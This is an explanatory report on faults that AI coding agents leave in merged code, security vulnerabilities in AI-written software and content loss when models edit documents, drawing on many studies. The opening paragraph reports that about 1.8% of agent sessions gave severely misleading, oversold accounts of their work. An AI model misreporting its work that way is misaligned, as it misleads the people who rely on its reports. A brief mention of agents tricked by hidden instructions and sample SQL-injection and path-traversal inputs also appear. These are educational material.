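The 1.8% is a rough figure. The judge was instructed to treat doubtful cases as not severe, and claims that misled by omission were hard to detect, so the true rate may be higher. The researchers checked the judge against only a small set of human-labelled sessions, so its error rate is uncertain. The figure also doesn't show how many of the oversold sessions left a fault in the finished code. If the rate held elsewhere, a team running 50 sessions a week would receive about one severely misleading report a week.

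## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

After code passes its tests and review and is merged, the project's history usually records the date, author and message of every later edit. Researchers can use these records to find signs that an earlier change was faulty. They count repairs, look for reverts (commits that undo an earlier change) or measure how long lines last before somebody edits them. Several teams have done this for code written by AI agents, and their results appear to conflict.

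### Tracing a fix back to its cause

A common way to date a software fault is to work back from its fix. In the SZZ method, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005 and which is named for their initials, a researcher collects commits that fix bugs and notes which lines each fix changed or removed. The command "git blame" then shows which commit last edited those lines before the fix, and that commit counts as the one that introduced the bug.

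Suppose a developer repairs the invoice export by rewriting the line that sets the month boundary. SZZ correctly traces the fault from the old line to the agent's commit of 12 March. If a colleague had renamed a variable in that line on 12 June, SZZ would instead identify the June commit, and the fault would look three months younger than it is. If a fix only adds something, such as a missing definition, SZZ has no old line to trace.

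*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects earlier measurements of these errors. Tracing whole lines leads to the right commit in 75% to 91% of cases. Switching the algorithm that compares two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated edits, which SZZ traces as if they were part of the fix.

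A more basic limit for late harms is that SZZ starts from a fix, so its results omit any fault that nobody has found.

### Faults that nobody has found yet

Suppose a team follows ten agent-written programs and records when each first needs a repair. One needs a repair on day 20. Four are recent and can be followed for only 60 days, during which none needs a repair. Of the other five, one needs a repair on day 90. A simple count gives 80% without a repair by day 90, but that figure includes the four recent programs as if they had lasted 90 days.

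Statisticians call those four observations censored, because the team knows only that each program lasted at least 60 days. The Kaplan-Meier method uses censored observations for as long as they last. It estimates the share of programs that get past day t without a repair as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where the product runs over all repair dates up to t, dᵢ is the number of first repairs on that date, and nᵢ is the number of programs that were still unrepaired and under observation just before it. In the example, the result is (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/5), or 72%. Plotted against time, these estimates form a survival curve.

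Researchers often compare two groups by estimating a hazard ratio. If agent code has a hazard ratio of 0.8 against human code, a line of agent code that nobody has edited yet is 20% less likely to be edited on any given day than a similar line of human code. If the ratio is 1.5, the agent line is 50% more likely to be edited.

These methods make good use of incomplete observations, but they cannot show what happens after the study ends. Rahman and colleagues stopped observing on 31 December 2025. If a developer had merged the invoice export on 12 March 2025, they would have recorded it as code that lasted 294 days without a change. The first wrong export would have run two days after they stopped observing.

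A short follow-up period can reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical case, one group of developers leaves five faults per hundred changes, found after ten days on average, and another leaves ten, found after a year on average. If each group's remaining faults are found at a constant rate, a 30-day study would detect 4.8 faults per hundred changes in the first group and 0.8 in the second. A 90-day study would detect 5.0 and 2.2. The second group would look better in both studies, although it left twice as many faults.

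### What static analysis finds months later

Static analysis can find problems in code before they cause a failure. Liu and colleagues, who found the undefined names and swallowed errors described earlier, used it to check the files before and after each of 302,579 commits that five AI coding tools made to 6,299 popular public repositories. They then checked whether each new issue was still present in the project's latest version.

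The study counted 484,366 issues, although about 91% of the commits introduced none. The share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These differences may reflect how people use the tools as well as the tools themselves.

Of all the issues, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make a program harder to understand or change. An unused variable is a typical example. Smells are a form of technical debt, the extra work that a time-saving shortcut creates later. Most are not latent faults in the sense used here, because no input or date will make an unused variable cause a failure. The swallowed errors are an exception, since they can hide failures.

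The other issues were suspected mistakes in the program's behaviour (6.0%) and insecure patterns (4.7%). These are closer to latent faults, but they are unevenly spread. The 28,931 suspected mistakes came from only 1,650 commits, or about one commit in 183.

AI tools also remove issues. The commits in the study fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced more suspected mistakes and insecure patterns than they fixed, with about 1.5 insecure patterns added for every one removed. Tidying code is often repetitive, while finding a security problem usually requires some understanding of where the data comes from.

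Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track to the latest version of the code, 22.7% were still there. The table shows the share by age.

| Time since the issue appeared | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

The oldest and newest issues have nearly the same share still present, whereas steady cleanup would have left the oldest with the lowest share. Perhaps developers remove most issues within weeks and rarely return to the rest. But the four age groups contain different projects and tools, and the researchers checked each issue only once after it appeared, so the table isn't a survival curve and doesn't show when the missing issues disappeared.

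The study counted an issue as resolved if a developer deleted or completely rewrote the file containing it, even if nobody had noticed the issue, so the true persistence may be somewhat higher. In a manual check of 99 issues, the automatic judgement of whether an issue had survived was right about 85% of the time.

The 22.7% covers all types of issues together, so most of the surviving ones are probably code smells. Some are more serious. For example, in December 2024 Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, and it was still in the project's latest version. The program may run normally for years and then wait forever when a server doesn't respond.

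Liu and colleagues did not include a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving any trace, so a sample of supposedly human commits might contain AI work. They found that flawed code written by AI tools often stays in projects for months, but they cannot tell whether it stays longer than flawed code written by people. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human-written code also last a long time.

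### Agent code and human code side by side

Most of the comparisons with human code draw on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that researchers can attribute to five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Most of these comparisons use pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, so they describe older versions of these agents.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired an earlier one. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts. Other teams tracked the added lines. Rahman and colleagues summarise two such studies, one by Popescu and others and one by Xia and Miller, as well as an earlier study of their own. In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means developers changed agent code sooner than human code.

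| Study | What it counted | Follow-up | Agent code against human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes | 30 days | 3.7% against 2.3% of merged pull requests |
| Kraishan | Reverts | 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Devin 14.5%, humans 11.5%; other agents similar to humans |
| Popescu and others | Any change to the added lines | 3 days to 3 weeks | Sooner for every agent, by a small margin |
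| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | Up to a year | Hazard ratio 1.11, not significant |
| Xia and Miller | Changes that fix defects | Up to a year | Hazard ratio 1.49 |
| Rahman and Shihab's earlier study | Any change to a line | At least 5 months | Hazard ratio 0.83 |

The first row comes closest to counting faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first collected every later pull request in the same project that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files as the original, ignoring routine files such as changelogs. About a fifth of agent merges had such a follow-up within 30 days. Many of these follow-ups were unrelated to the original change, so a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each one repaired something specific that the original pull request had introduced. A researcher checked a sample of the follow-ups that the model judged to be repairs and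 agreed with 90% of them.

There were 74 verified fixes for 2,012 agent merges and 95 for 4,063 human merges over the same period. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents had about 13 more repaired pull requests per thousand than humans.

In both groups, half of the 30-day total arrived within the first week, compared with the less than a quarter expected at a steady rate. The first real use of the code probably exposed many of these early faults. The result does not show that faults in general surface early, because the study's criteria exclude any fix made after 30 days.

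A fault is fixed only if someone notices it. Both groups could have the same number of faults and still show this gap if people were about 1.6 times as likely to notice a fault in new agent code within a month. Some fixes may also complete a task the agent left unfinished. The agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the fixes. In a separate sample, Rahman and colleagues examined 20 commits in which Devin changed its own earlier code and found that 14 continued the original task or belonged to a series of similar ones.

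The number of commits in an agent pull request at the time of merging predicted whether it would later need a fix. Within the same project, and after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. Time spent under review had no significant association with later fixes. Pull requests that need many rounds of work may be harder to begin with, so this does not show that review was useless, but the length of a review is a poor measure of how thorough it was.

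Kraishan's revert rates are harder to interpret. He looked for revert-style messages among commits that changed the pull request's most-changed file in the next 90 days. This search misses rewrites that aren't labeled as reverts, and it could count a revert of some other change to the same file. The human rate of 11.5% is almost five times the rate of verified fixes in the first study, which suggests the measure is broad, although the follow-up was also three times as long.

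The low rate for Codex may also reflect the projects where people used it. Kraishan chose the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also contained agent work, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from other repositories. If those projects seldom revert anything, Codex would have a low rate whatever the quality of its code.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared how often agents and people introduced bugs, using 2,275 merged pull requests from each group, all from popular Python projects. Agent pull requests introduced bugs as often as human ones or less often, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is evidence against agents being much worse than people, but it does not establish that their code is safer.

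### How the measurement changes the answer

Rahman and colleagues asked how much of the disagreement comes from the way each team measured. Their earlier study had tested a suspicion, prompted by reports from the analytics company GitClear, that agent code needs replacing soon after it is merged. It found the opposite on average, but the result depended on how they set up the comparison. The new study used the same data, 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories.

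They identified nine choices that every such study has to make:

- how to follow a line when it moves
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- which edits count as a change
- how to tell whether an edit repairs a defect
- whether to compare code across projects or within each project
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who edited it

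They then combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses, which they call specifications. Half compare human code with code by Devin, an agent that developers hand whole tasks to. The other half compare it with code by the four other agents, which developers supervise to varying degrees.

The choice of files had a large effect on the results. Projects often contain files generated by a tool or copied from elsewhere, and a routine update may replace every line of such a file at once. About 96% of the lines in these files came from human pull requests, most of them from a single file. Excluding these lines lowered the apparent share of human lines changed within the study period from 46.5% to 25.0% and raised the hazard ratio for Devin from 0.39 to 0.90.

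Long pull requests can distort the results in a similar way. One Devin pull request contained 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin lines in the study, and developers later changed few of them. Counting each line once gave Devin a hazard ratio of 0.90, which suggests durable code. Counting each pull request once gave 1.19, and counting each block of consecutive lines gave 1.56.

A study's results also depend on how it tracks lines. Some pipelines check whether the same text is still at the same line number, but inserting code above a line changes its number, so an unchanged line can be counted as changed. A manual check found that only about 36% of the changes this method reported were real. About 99% of the changes reported by a method that tracks lines through moves and file renames were real, although it missed some others.

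The conclusion about Devin depended most on how Rahman and colleagues calculated uncertainty. One commit can rewrite hundreds of lines at once, so those lines provide much less information than hundreds of separate events. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only three did. Randomly shuffling the labels on the pull requests produced about as many such results.

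None of the 22 within-project comparisons found a difference between Devin's code and human code, but only 31 repositories contained both. The main comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller difference that would still matter to a project's maintainers.

The result for the four supervised agents was more stable. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, more than chance would produce. There was no significant difference in 19, and developers changed the agents' code sooner in one. The longer survival came mainly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories. The other three agents individually showed no clear difference.

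A line that nobody changes may be correct, or it may be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Longer survival is therefore evidence that code is not rewritten often, but it could mean either fewer latent faults or more.

The reason for a change is more informative, if researchers can identify it. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with three language models for this task. The rules classified one commit as a defect repair because its message began with "fix:", but it mainly restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass an automatic formatting check. The language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed earlier code were repairs, for both agent-written and human-written code.

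This casts some doubt on Xia and Miller's finding that agent code needs more corrective changes. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio for repairs was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was significant. Such a result is therefore fragile, but Xia and Miller's may still be correct. They used different projects, and their labelling rules agreed closely with human judgement on a sample of 100 commits.

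The comparison by Rahman and colleagues also does not overturn the higher rate of verified fixes, because they could count only whether anyone changed a pull request's code within 30 days, which is a different outcome. The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues remains the most direct evidence that agent code needs more repairs soon after merging, though the extra repairs may partly reflect closer attention to that code.

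### Whether the code becomes harder to maintain

A project may gradually become harder to repair even if each change works. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and others of 807 repositories that had adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but the increase in the code's complexity persisted. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in projects that did not. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although complexity only indirectly measures how hard the next repair will be.

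Liu and colleagues also found that the number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Much of this growth reflects rapid adoption of the tools. Almost half of the surviving issues were less than three months old, as were almost half of the commits. A project that accepts ten times as much code can accumulate ten times as many issues without a decline in code quality, but its maintainers still have to deal with them.

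Kraishan reached a more favourable conclusion. He found that over 90 days, no agent's code needed more follow-up work per line than human code, and Claude Code's needed much less. The second result is largely due to how he calculated the rate, dividing the number of later commits to one file by the number of lines changed in the whole pull request. Claude Code's median pull request had 495 changed lines, against 52 for humans, so the same number of later commits would give it just over a tenth of the human rate. When he counted later commits without dividing by size, the difference was negligible.

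A project's ability to deal with late faults also depends on who does the follow-up work. Agents opened most of the verified fixes to their own pull requests, but those fixes are only a small part of maintenance. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that were the first to change some of the agents' lines. Devin returned to its own code after a median of 2.8 days. Agents made about a quarter of the changes to Devin's code in the first week, but only 14% over the full period.

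Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that if an agent writes a change and makes the early repairs itself, nobody on the team may learn about the code. In human teams, experienced colleagues take over abandoned code because they learned about it while its author was still active. If a fault appears in the agent's code a year later, someone would have to work out what the code was supposed to do before trying to repair it.

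## Security vulnerabilities that wait for an attacker

Users notice many of a program's faults simply by using it, but they rarely notice security vulnerabilities this way, because the program works correctly for everyone who uses it honestly.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a famous example. To check that a connection was still active, a computer could send a web server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. The server never checked the stated length. If an attacker sent four characters and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server returned the four characters and then whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. Ordinary software stated the true length and always got the right reply. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, trace the flaw to a version released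 on 14 March 2012. OpenSSL's developers fixed it 754 days later, when up to 66% of all websites were vulnerable.

A vulnerability causes harm when someone searches for a weakness and designs an input to exploit it, whereas the invoice export failed on ordinary invoices that happened to arrive late in the evening. Tests with realistic data reveal little because that data comes from honest users. The wait is also harder to predict than in the earlier model, where the trigger was equally likely on any day. An obscure program may attract no attention for years and then face hundreds of attacks in the week after someone publishes a flaw in it.

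Hanqing Zhao, who tracks vulnerabilities in AI-written code, points out in Georgia Tech's April 2026 news article *Bad Vibes* that AI models tend to repeat their mistakes. An attacker who finds a faulty pattern in one project can therefore look for it in thousands of others.

Attackers can exploit some insecure code only after a later change. In the hysteria2 project, Copilot wrote a line that ran a command through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The command was fixed text, so an attacker could not alter it. But if a developer later inserted a user's text into the command, the user could add a second command, and the shell would run both. Liu and colleagues call such a pattern security debt. A later commit removed the shell from that line before anyone made such a change.

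### A table name that could become a command

Microsoft develops Data Formulator, an open-source tool for exploring data, with some help from Copilot. In a 2025 commit, Copilot added a feature for refreshing data. The server receives the name of a table and puts it into a query in SQL, a language for giving instructions to databases. In simplified form, the query for a table of sales would be:

SELECT * FROM sales

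This asks the database for everything in the table. The name comes from the user, however, and an attacker can send any text in its place, such as "sales; DROP TABLE sales". The server would then send the database this instruction:

SELECT * FROM sales; DROP TABLE sales

Programmers have known about SQL injection for decades. In this kind of attack, someone inserts their own commands into a database query. If the database accepts several commands at once, an insertion could make it return a table and then delete it. Other insertions could fetch data that the user has no right to see.

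Every test with a real table name would have passed. The usual defence is a placeholder, which makes the database treat the user's text as a value and never as a command. Placeholders work for values such as a customer's surname, but databases generally don't allow them for table names, so the programmer has to check the name against a list of permitted tables. A reviewer needs to know this exception as well as the general rule.

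The possible damage depends on who can reach the server and what the program is allowed to do in the database. Someone who runs the tool alone on a laptop faces little risk, but a company that shares one copy among many employees could lose confidential data.

The unsafe query stayed in the project for several weeks, until the maintainer removed it while reorganising the code, perhaps without recognising the danger. Liu and colleagues report no attack, so the query seems to have done no harm. They found it with Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches for insecure patterns. Semgrep could have flagged the line on the day Copilot wrote it.

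A 27 March 2026 entry in the *Mend.io Vulnerability Database* describes a program that lets AI assistants query Azure Data Explorer, a Microsoft database service. Three of its functions insert a table name into a query without checking it. The entry does not state whether AI wrote these functions. It notes that the attacker could be an AI agent that someone has tricked with instructions hidden in text it reads.

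### How long vulnerabilities last

A vulnerability can be in a project's code without being open to attack, so Blessing and colleagues distinguish two periods. The codebase lifetime is how long the flaw exists in the source code before someone notices it. The exploitable lifetime runs from the release of the flawed code until its users install a fix. It is zero if a developer finds the flaw before the release, and it continues for years after the developers have fixed the code if a company never updates its server.

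The longest records cover software that people wrote, almost all of it before coding agents existed. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) used public advisories about open-source packages. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) traced fixes to Android, Google's phone operating system. Blessing and colleagues compared the release dates of flawed and fixed versions of three encryption libraries.

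| Study | Start of the period | End of the period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | First version listed as affected | Disclosure | Typically 218 weeks (1,526 days) |
| Farhang and colleagues, minimum | Newest line that the fix removed | Android security bulletin | Mean of 883 days |
| Farhang and colleagues, maximum | Oldest line that the fix removed | Android security bulletin | Mean of 1,350 days |
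| Blessing and colleagues | Release of the first affected version | Release of the repaired version | Median of 1,527 days |

The first and last results differ by only one day by coincidence, since the studies measured different periods in different software. GitHub warns that its figure is probably too high. An advisory often lists every version before the fix as affected, even if the flaw was introduced much later than the first version. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-41094* (2026), a public database record, describes another vulnerability in Data Formulator, which let attackers run their own code. It lists the commit that introduced the flaw as unknown and treats every commit before the fix as affected. A researcher who took this literally would date the flaw to the project's first day.

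Blessing and colleagues tried to avoid this error by using only libraries that carefully recorded affected versions. Of the 201 vulnerabilities they studied, 143 came from OpenSSL, so the overall median mostly describes that library. The median was 1.65 years for GnuTLS and 12.43 years for Mozilla's library. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because many people install fixes late.

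Farhang and colleagues used the SZZ method, so unrelated edits in a fix distorted some of their results. Some of their maximum lifetimes exceed 6,000 days, longer than Android had existed. The method also misses fixes that only add lines, a common way to repair a vulnerability, so their 549 cases may differ from the vulnerabilities left out. They found no significant difference in lifetime between critical flaws and less serious ones, whereas GitHub found that people disclosed critical flaws sooner.

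All three studies cover only vulnerabilities that somebody found, and the ones still hidden could be older or younger than these.

Repair is usually much faster than discovery. GitHub found that after disclosure, developers typically needed 4.4 weeks to release a fix, and the alert to other projects took another 10 weeks. Among projects that applied the fix, the quickest quarter typically did so within a week of the alert. Counting that week, discovery took up 93% of the whole period. If GitHub's figure of 218 weeks for discovery were twice the true one, the share would still be 88%.

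*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how long projects took to finish repairing a flaw after a public sign of it appeared. The median was 34 days, and about a fifth were still unresolved after 150 days. The study excluded repairs that came more than a year after publication, so the true median is probably longer.

A public fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Android uses code from Linux and from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and both publish their own fixes. Farhang and colleagues found that Linux fixes had been public for an average of 325 days, and Qualcomm fixes for 308, when Google included them in an Android bulletin. During that time, an attacker could study a fix and use it to attack phones that had not yet received it.

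Given these lifetimes, the depth of a review matters more than its speed when a vulnerability is hidden. If a flaw would otherwise remain exploitable for 1,527 days, a review that finds it three weeks after release prevents almost 99% of the exposure, while a live supervisor who overlooks it prevents none. Once the flaw is public, however, a three-week delay can matter a great deal because attackers know where to look.

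The lifetimes also suggest that most vulnerabilities in agent-written code remain undiscovered, since most of this code is less than two years old. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, with the same median of 1,527 days, they would find 15% within one year and 28% within two. The real rate could be higher, particularly if AI systems do much of the searching.

### Counting vulnerabilities from AI tools

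Since May 2025, Georgia Tech's SSLab has been looking for publicly reported vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. It publishes the results on a website called *Vibe Security Radar*, named after "vibe coding", in which people let AI write software and barely read the result.

The team starts with public advisories, including CVEs, and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. It then uses git blame, much as in SZZ, to find the commits that added the faulty lines. According to the method page of the Vibe Security Radar, the team next searches those commits for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line that names the tool as co-author or the email address of a bot. A language model examines the fix to identify the cause of the vulnerability, then assesses whether each AI-signed commit introduced it. The team drops a case if none did.

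By the time of the April article, the team had scanned over 43,000 advisories and confirmed 74 cases, 14 of them critical and 25 of high severity. About 18 of the 74 dated from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The website's count up to 24 March 2026 was 78 cases from 46,831 advisories.

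The true total is almost certainly larger than the count. Copilot's suggestions inside a code editor leave no trace in a commit, and developers can delete the traces that other tools leave. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code, but his team could confirm only about 20 of them because the developers had removed most of the signatures. Many vulnerabilities never receive a public identifier, and the method does not cover closed-source software. Zhao estimates that open-source projects contain five to ten times as many cases as the total counted, or roughly 400 to 700.

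The team based that estimate on its impression of projects like OpenClaw, not on a sample. The count can reasonably be treated as a lower bound on the scale of the problem, although individual entries may be wrong because git blame may pick the wrong commit or the language model may misclassify a borderline case.

The method can trace a vulnerability only if it has a fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories had one. The 78 vulnerabilities traced to AI are about 0.7% of the advisories with a fix. They are 0.17% of all the advisories, but that isn't AI's share of vulnerabilities, because the rest of the advisories couldn't be traced. Even the 0.7% doesn't show whether AI-written code is safe, since many of the advisories concern code from before AI coding tools were common. It also can't be fairly compared with Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits, which Zhao says was over 4% in a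 recent month. That would compare recent commits with many years of vulnerabilities and make Claude Code look remarkably safe.

The rise from January to March is hard to interpret for a similar reason. These are the months when people disclosed the vulnerabilities, not when the tools wrote the code. Before an advisory appears, somebody has to find and report the flaw, and usually somebody fixes it too. A month with more disclosures may reflect more AI-written code, more people searching, or a burst of attention to one project. OpenClaw has about 20 confirmed cases, more than a quarter of the total, so attention to that project alone could noticeably change the monthly counts.

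In one of the OpenClaw cases, an administrator could restrict messages from Synology Chat, a workplace messaging service, to people on a list. If the list was empty, the program accepted messages from everyone instead of no one, so anyone with access to the service could make the agent use its tools. The website attributes the flaw to Claude Code. It affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. Those numbers appear to be release dates, in which case new releases contained the flaw for only a few days. The collection began in 2025 and covers tools only slightly older than that, so it cannot yet include a flaw that takes four years to find, and the cases found so far are likely to be the ones that were easier to find.

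### What a flagged pull request proves

Researchers can scan the code itself instead of waiting for a public advisory. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They searched for words such as "vulnerability" and "injection", then had a language model discard irrelevant results, which left 675 pull requests about security. For each one, they ran Semgrep on the project before and after the agent's change and counted only the new findings.

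Semgrep flagged at least one new problem in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%). Its 853 findings were concentrated in a few places, with 109 in a single pull request. The most common finding, with 306 instances, was an inefficient regular expression, a text-search pattern that an attacker can sometimes slow to a standstill with a carefully chosen input. Of those 306, 289 were in Copilot pull requests that maintainers had rejected. Because the findings are so concentrated, the share of pull requests with a finding is more informative than the number of findings.

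A flag proves only that the code matches a pattern that is often dangerous. To establish a vulnerability, someone has to show that an attacker's input can reach the flagged line and that nothing along the way makes that input harmless. The shell command in hysteria2 was worth flagging, but nobody could have attacked it while its text was fixed. Even a security issue that Liu and colleagues manually confirmed as real could be an insecure pattern that nobody could yet exploit.

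The absence of a flag proves even less, because a general rule can recognise a query that includes a user's text but can't determine that an empty list in OpenClaw should mean "nobody". Zhao gives the example of an agent that builds a service without a login, which he calls a design flaw. Such a service may contain no single suspicious line for a scanner to find.

Maintainers merged flagged pull requests about as often as unflagged ones. The rates that Rabbi and colleagues report for each agent imply that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) had at least one Semgrep finding, compared with 29 of the 219 closed without merging (13%). Some reviewers may have examined the flagged code and correctly decided it was safe. But these were security changes, which one would expect reviewers to read carefully, and rejections often had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests. The similar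 percentages are not evidence that review kept out the kinds of code Semgrep looks for.

Liu and colleagues also used Semgrep and found security issues in only 1.7% of the AI-signed commits they studied. Much of the difference from 15.4% probably comes from what each team counted. A pull request can contain many commits, and a change about security is more likely to handle passwords, access files or perform other sensitive operations. The most common security issue in Liu and colleagues' data was a possible path traversal, where a user supplies a file name such as "../secrets.txt" to reach a file outside the permitted folder.

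### Comparing agents with people

Neither rate shows whether agents write less secure code than people. Rabbi and colleagues' 15.4% has no matching figure for human pull requests about security. Those may also be flagged often, because they involve the same risky operations. Liu and colleagues had no human baseline either.

There are some reasons to expect agents to do worse. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearce and others in which about 40% of AI-generated code for security-sensitive tasks contained serious vulnerabilities. They also cite research that found developers trusted AI-generated code too much and accepted it without proper checks. In Liu and colleagues' own data, AI commits added more insecure patterns than they removed.

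None of this establishes a difference between AI and human code, however. Pearce and others chose tasks where security mistakes were likely, and their 40% figure comes from early versions of Copilot. Human developers may also add more insecure patterns than they remove, as one would expect in any growing project. GitHub ran its own static analysis tool, CodeQL, on several thousand popular projects and found that the number of potential vulnerabilities rose with the amount of code. A line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce one as a line written in 2016, so human programmers had not measurably improved in the years just before AI tools arrived.

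Specialists make these mistakes too. Blessing and colleagues counted between 0.8 and 1.8 CVEs per thousand lines of net code growth in four versions of OpenSSL from 2005 to 2015. The version that introduced Heartbleed had the highest rate, possibly because so many people examined OpenSSL after that bug was discovered. Little-used code written by agents could have just as many flaws but no CVEs because nobody has examined it.

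A fair comparison would use the same rules to scan agent and human changes of the same kind from the same projects and months, then test by hand which flagged lines an attacker could exploit. Even if both had the same rate of exploitable vulnerabilities per line, agents could still increase the total by writing more code.

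## Corrupted documents, datasets and research results

Agents also edit spreadsheets, contracts, databases and research papers. A fault in one of these may be just a wrong number in a cell or a name in the wrong list. It is often harder to notice than a fault in a program, and people spread it when they copy from the document.

### Why a wrong value goes unnoticed

Python stops with an error when it reaches an undefined name, but a spreadsheet gives no warning when a cell contains 1,540 instead of 1,450. Both are valid numbers, so every formula that uses the cell still works and gives a slightly wrong answer. Automatic checks for missing entries, text in a column of numbers or values far outside the usual range would probably miss the mistake. To recognise it, somebody has to know the true figure or compare the cell with its source document.

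Copying makes the fault harder to remove. Suppose the cell feeds a quarterly total, an employee pastes the total into a report, and a manager who never sees the cell uses the report to set next year's budget. If the employee later corrects the cell, the total in the spreadsheet updates, but the report and the budget stay wrong.

The difference from code is one of degree, since the invoice export also failed silently.

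### Editing a document and undoing the edit

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how well language models preserve documents through a long series of edits. It focuses on delegated work, which Microsoft Research's follow-up post *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) defines as work where a user entrusts an AI system with multi-step changes to important files and checks little between the steps.

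The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a document, usually of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and five to ten editing tasks. It also contains documents irrelevant to the task, as a real office folder would.

Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version for comparison, which an expert would have to write. The researchers avoided this by using edits that a model can undo. For example, one instruction might ask it to split a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, and the inverse instruction would ask it to merge the files again. Sorting a list destroys the old order, so a task of that kind also asks the model to record the order in a separate file. If s is the original document and M is the model, one round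 trip is

t = M(s, edit)

ŝ = M(t, inverse edit)

score = sim(s, ŝ)

The function sim returns 100% if the restored document ŝ has the same content as the original. The researchers wrote a program for each domain that extracts the meaningful parts, such as the ingredients in a recipe or the entries in a ledger, and ignores formatting. Each restored document is the input to the next round trip, and ten round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session, so the model has no record of what the document used to contain.

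A model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers had another model inspect 12,409 edits. The tested model had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, and only part in 16.7%. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may make the models look somewhat better than they are.

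### How much content survived

The researchers tested 19 models. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average over 20 interactions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 96.8% after two interactions and 80.9% after twenty. If it had lost the same fraction of the remaining content in each interaction, that fraction would be about 1% (1 − 0.809^(1/20)). A user who accepted 99% accuracy for one interaction might not expect to lose almost a fifth of the document after twenty.

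Several conditions affected the result. The table shows GPT 5.4's scores after 20 interactions, with a comparison from the same experiment in each row.

| Condition | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model could use tools | 68.3% | 71.5% without tools |
| The folder had no irrelevant documents | 77.8% | 71.5% with them |
| The model repeated one edit and its inverse | 87.1% | 66.9% with varied edits |
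| The document had about 10,000 tokens | 59.9% | 91.4% with about 1,000 tokens |

The tools let a model run Python and read or write files, so it could sort a table with a short program instead of retyping it. All four models that the researchers tested with tools still did worse, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The loss also continued in longer runs, and GPT 5.4's score was 58.7% after 100 interactions.

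Python code was the main exception, losing less than 1% on average according to Microsoft Research. The researchers suggest that models do best in fields where developers can check answers automatically during training, and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a recipe is still the same. Models also did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. A team that has learned to trust an agent with Python therefore has little reason to assume it will handle a contract equally well.

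### Few errors, but large ones

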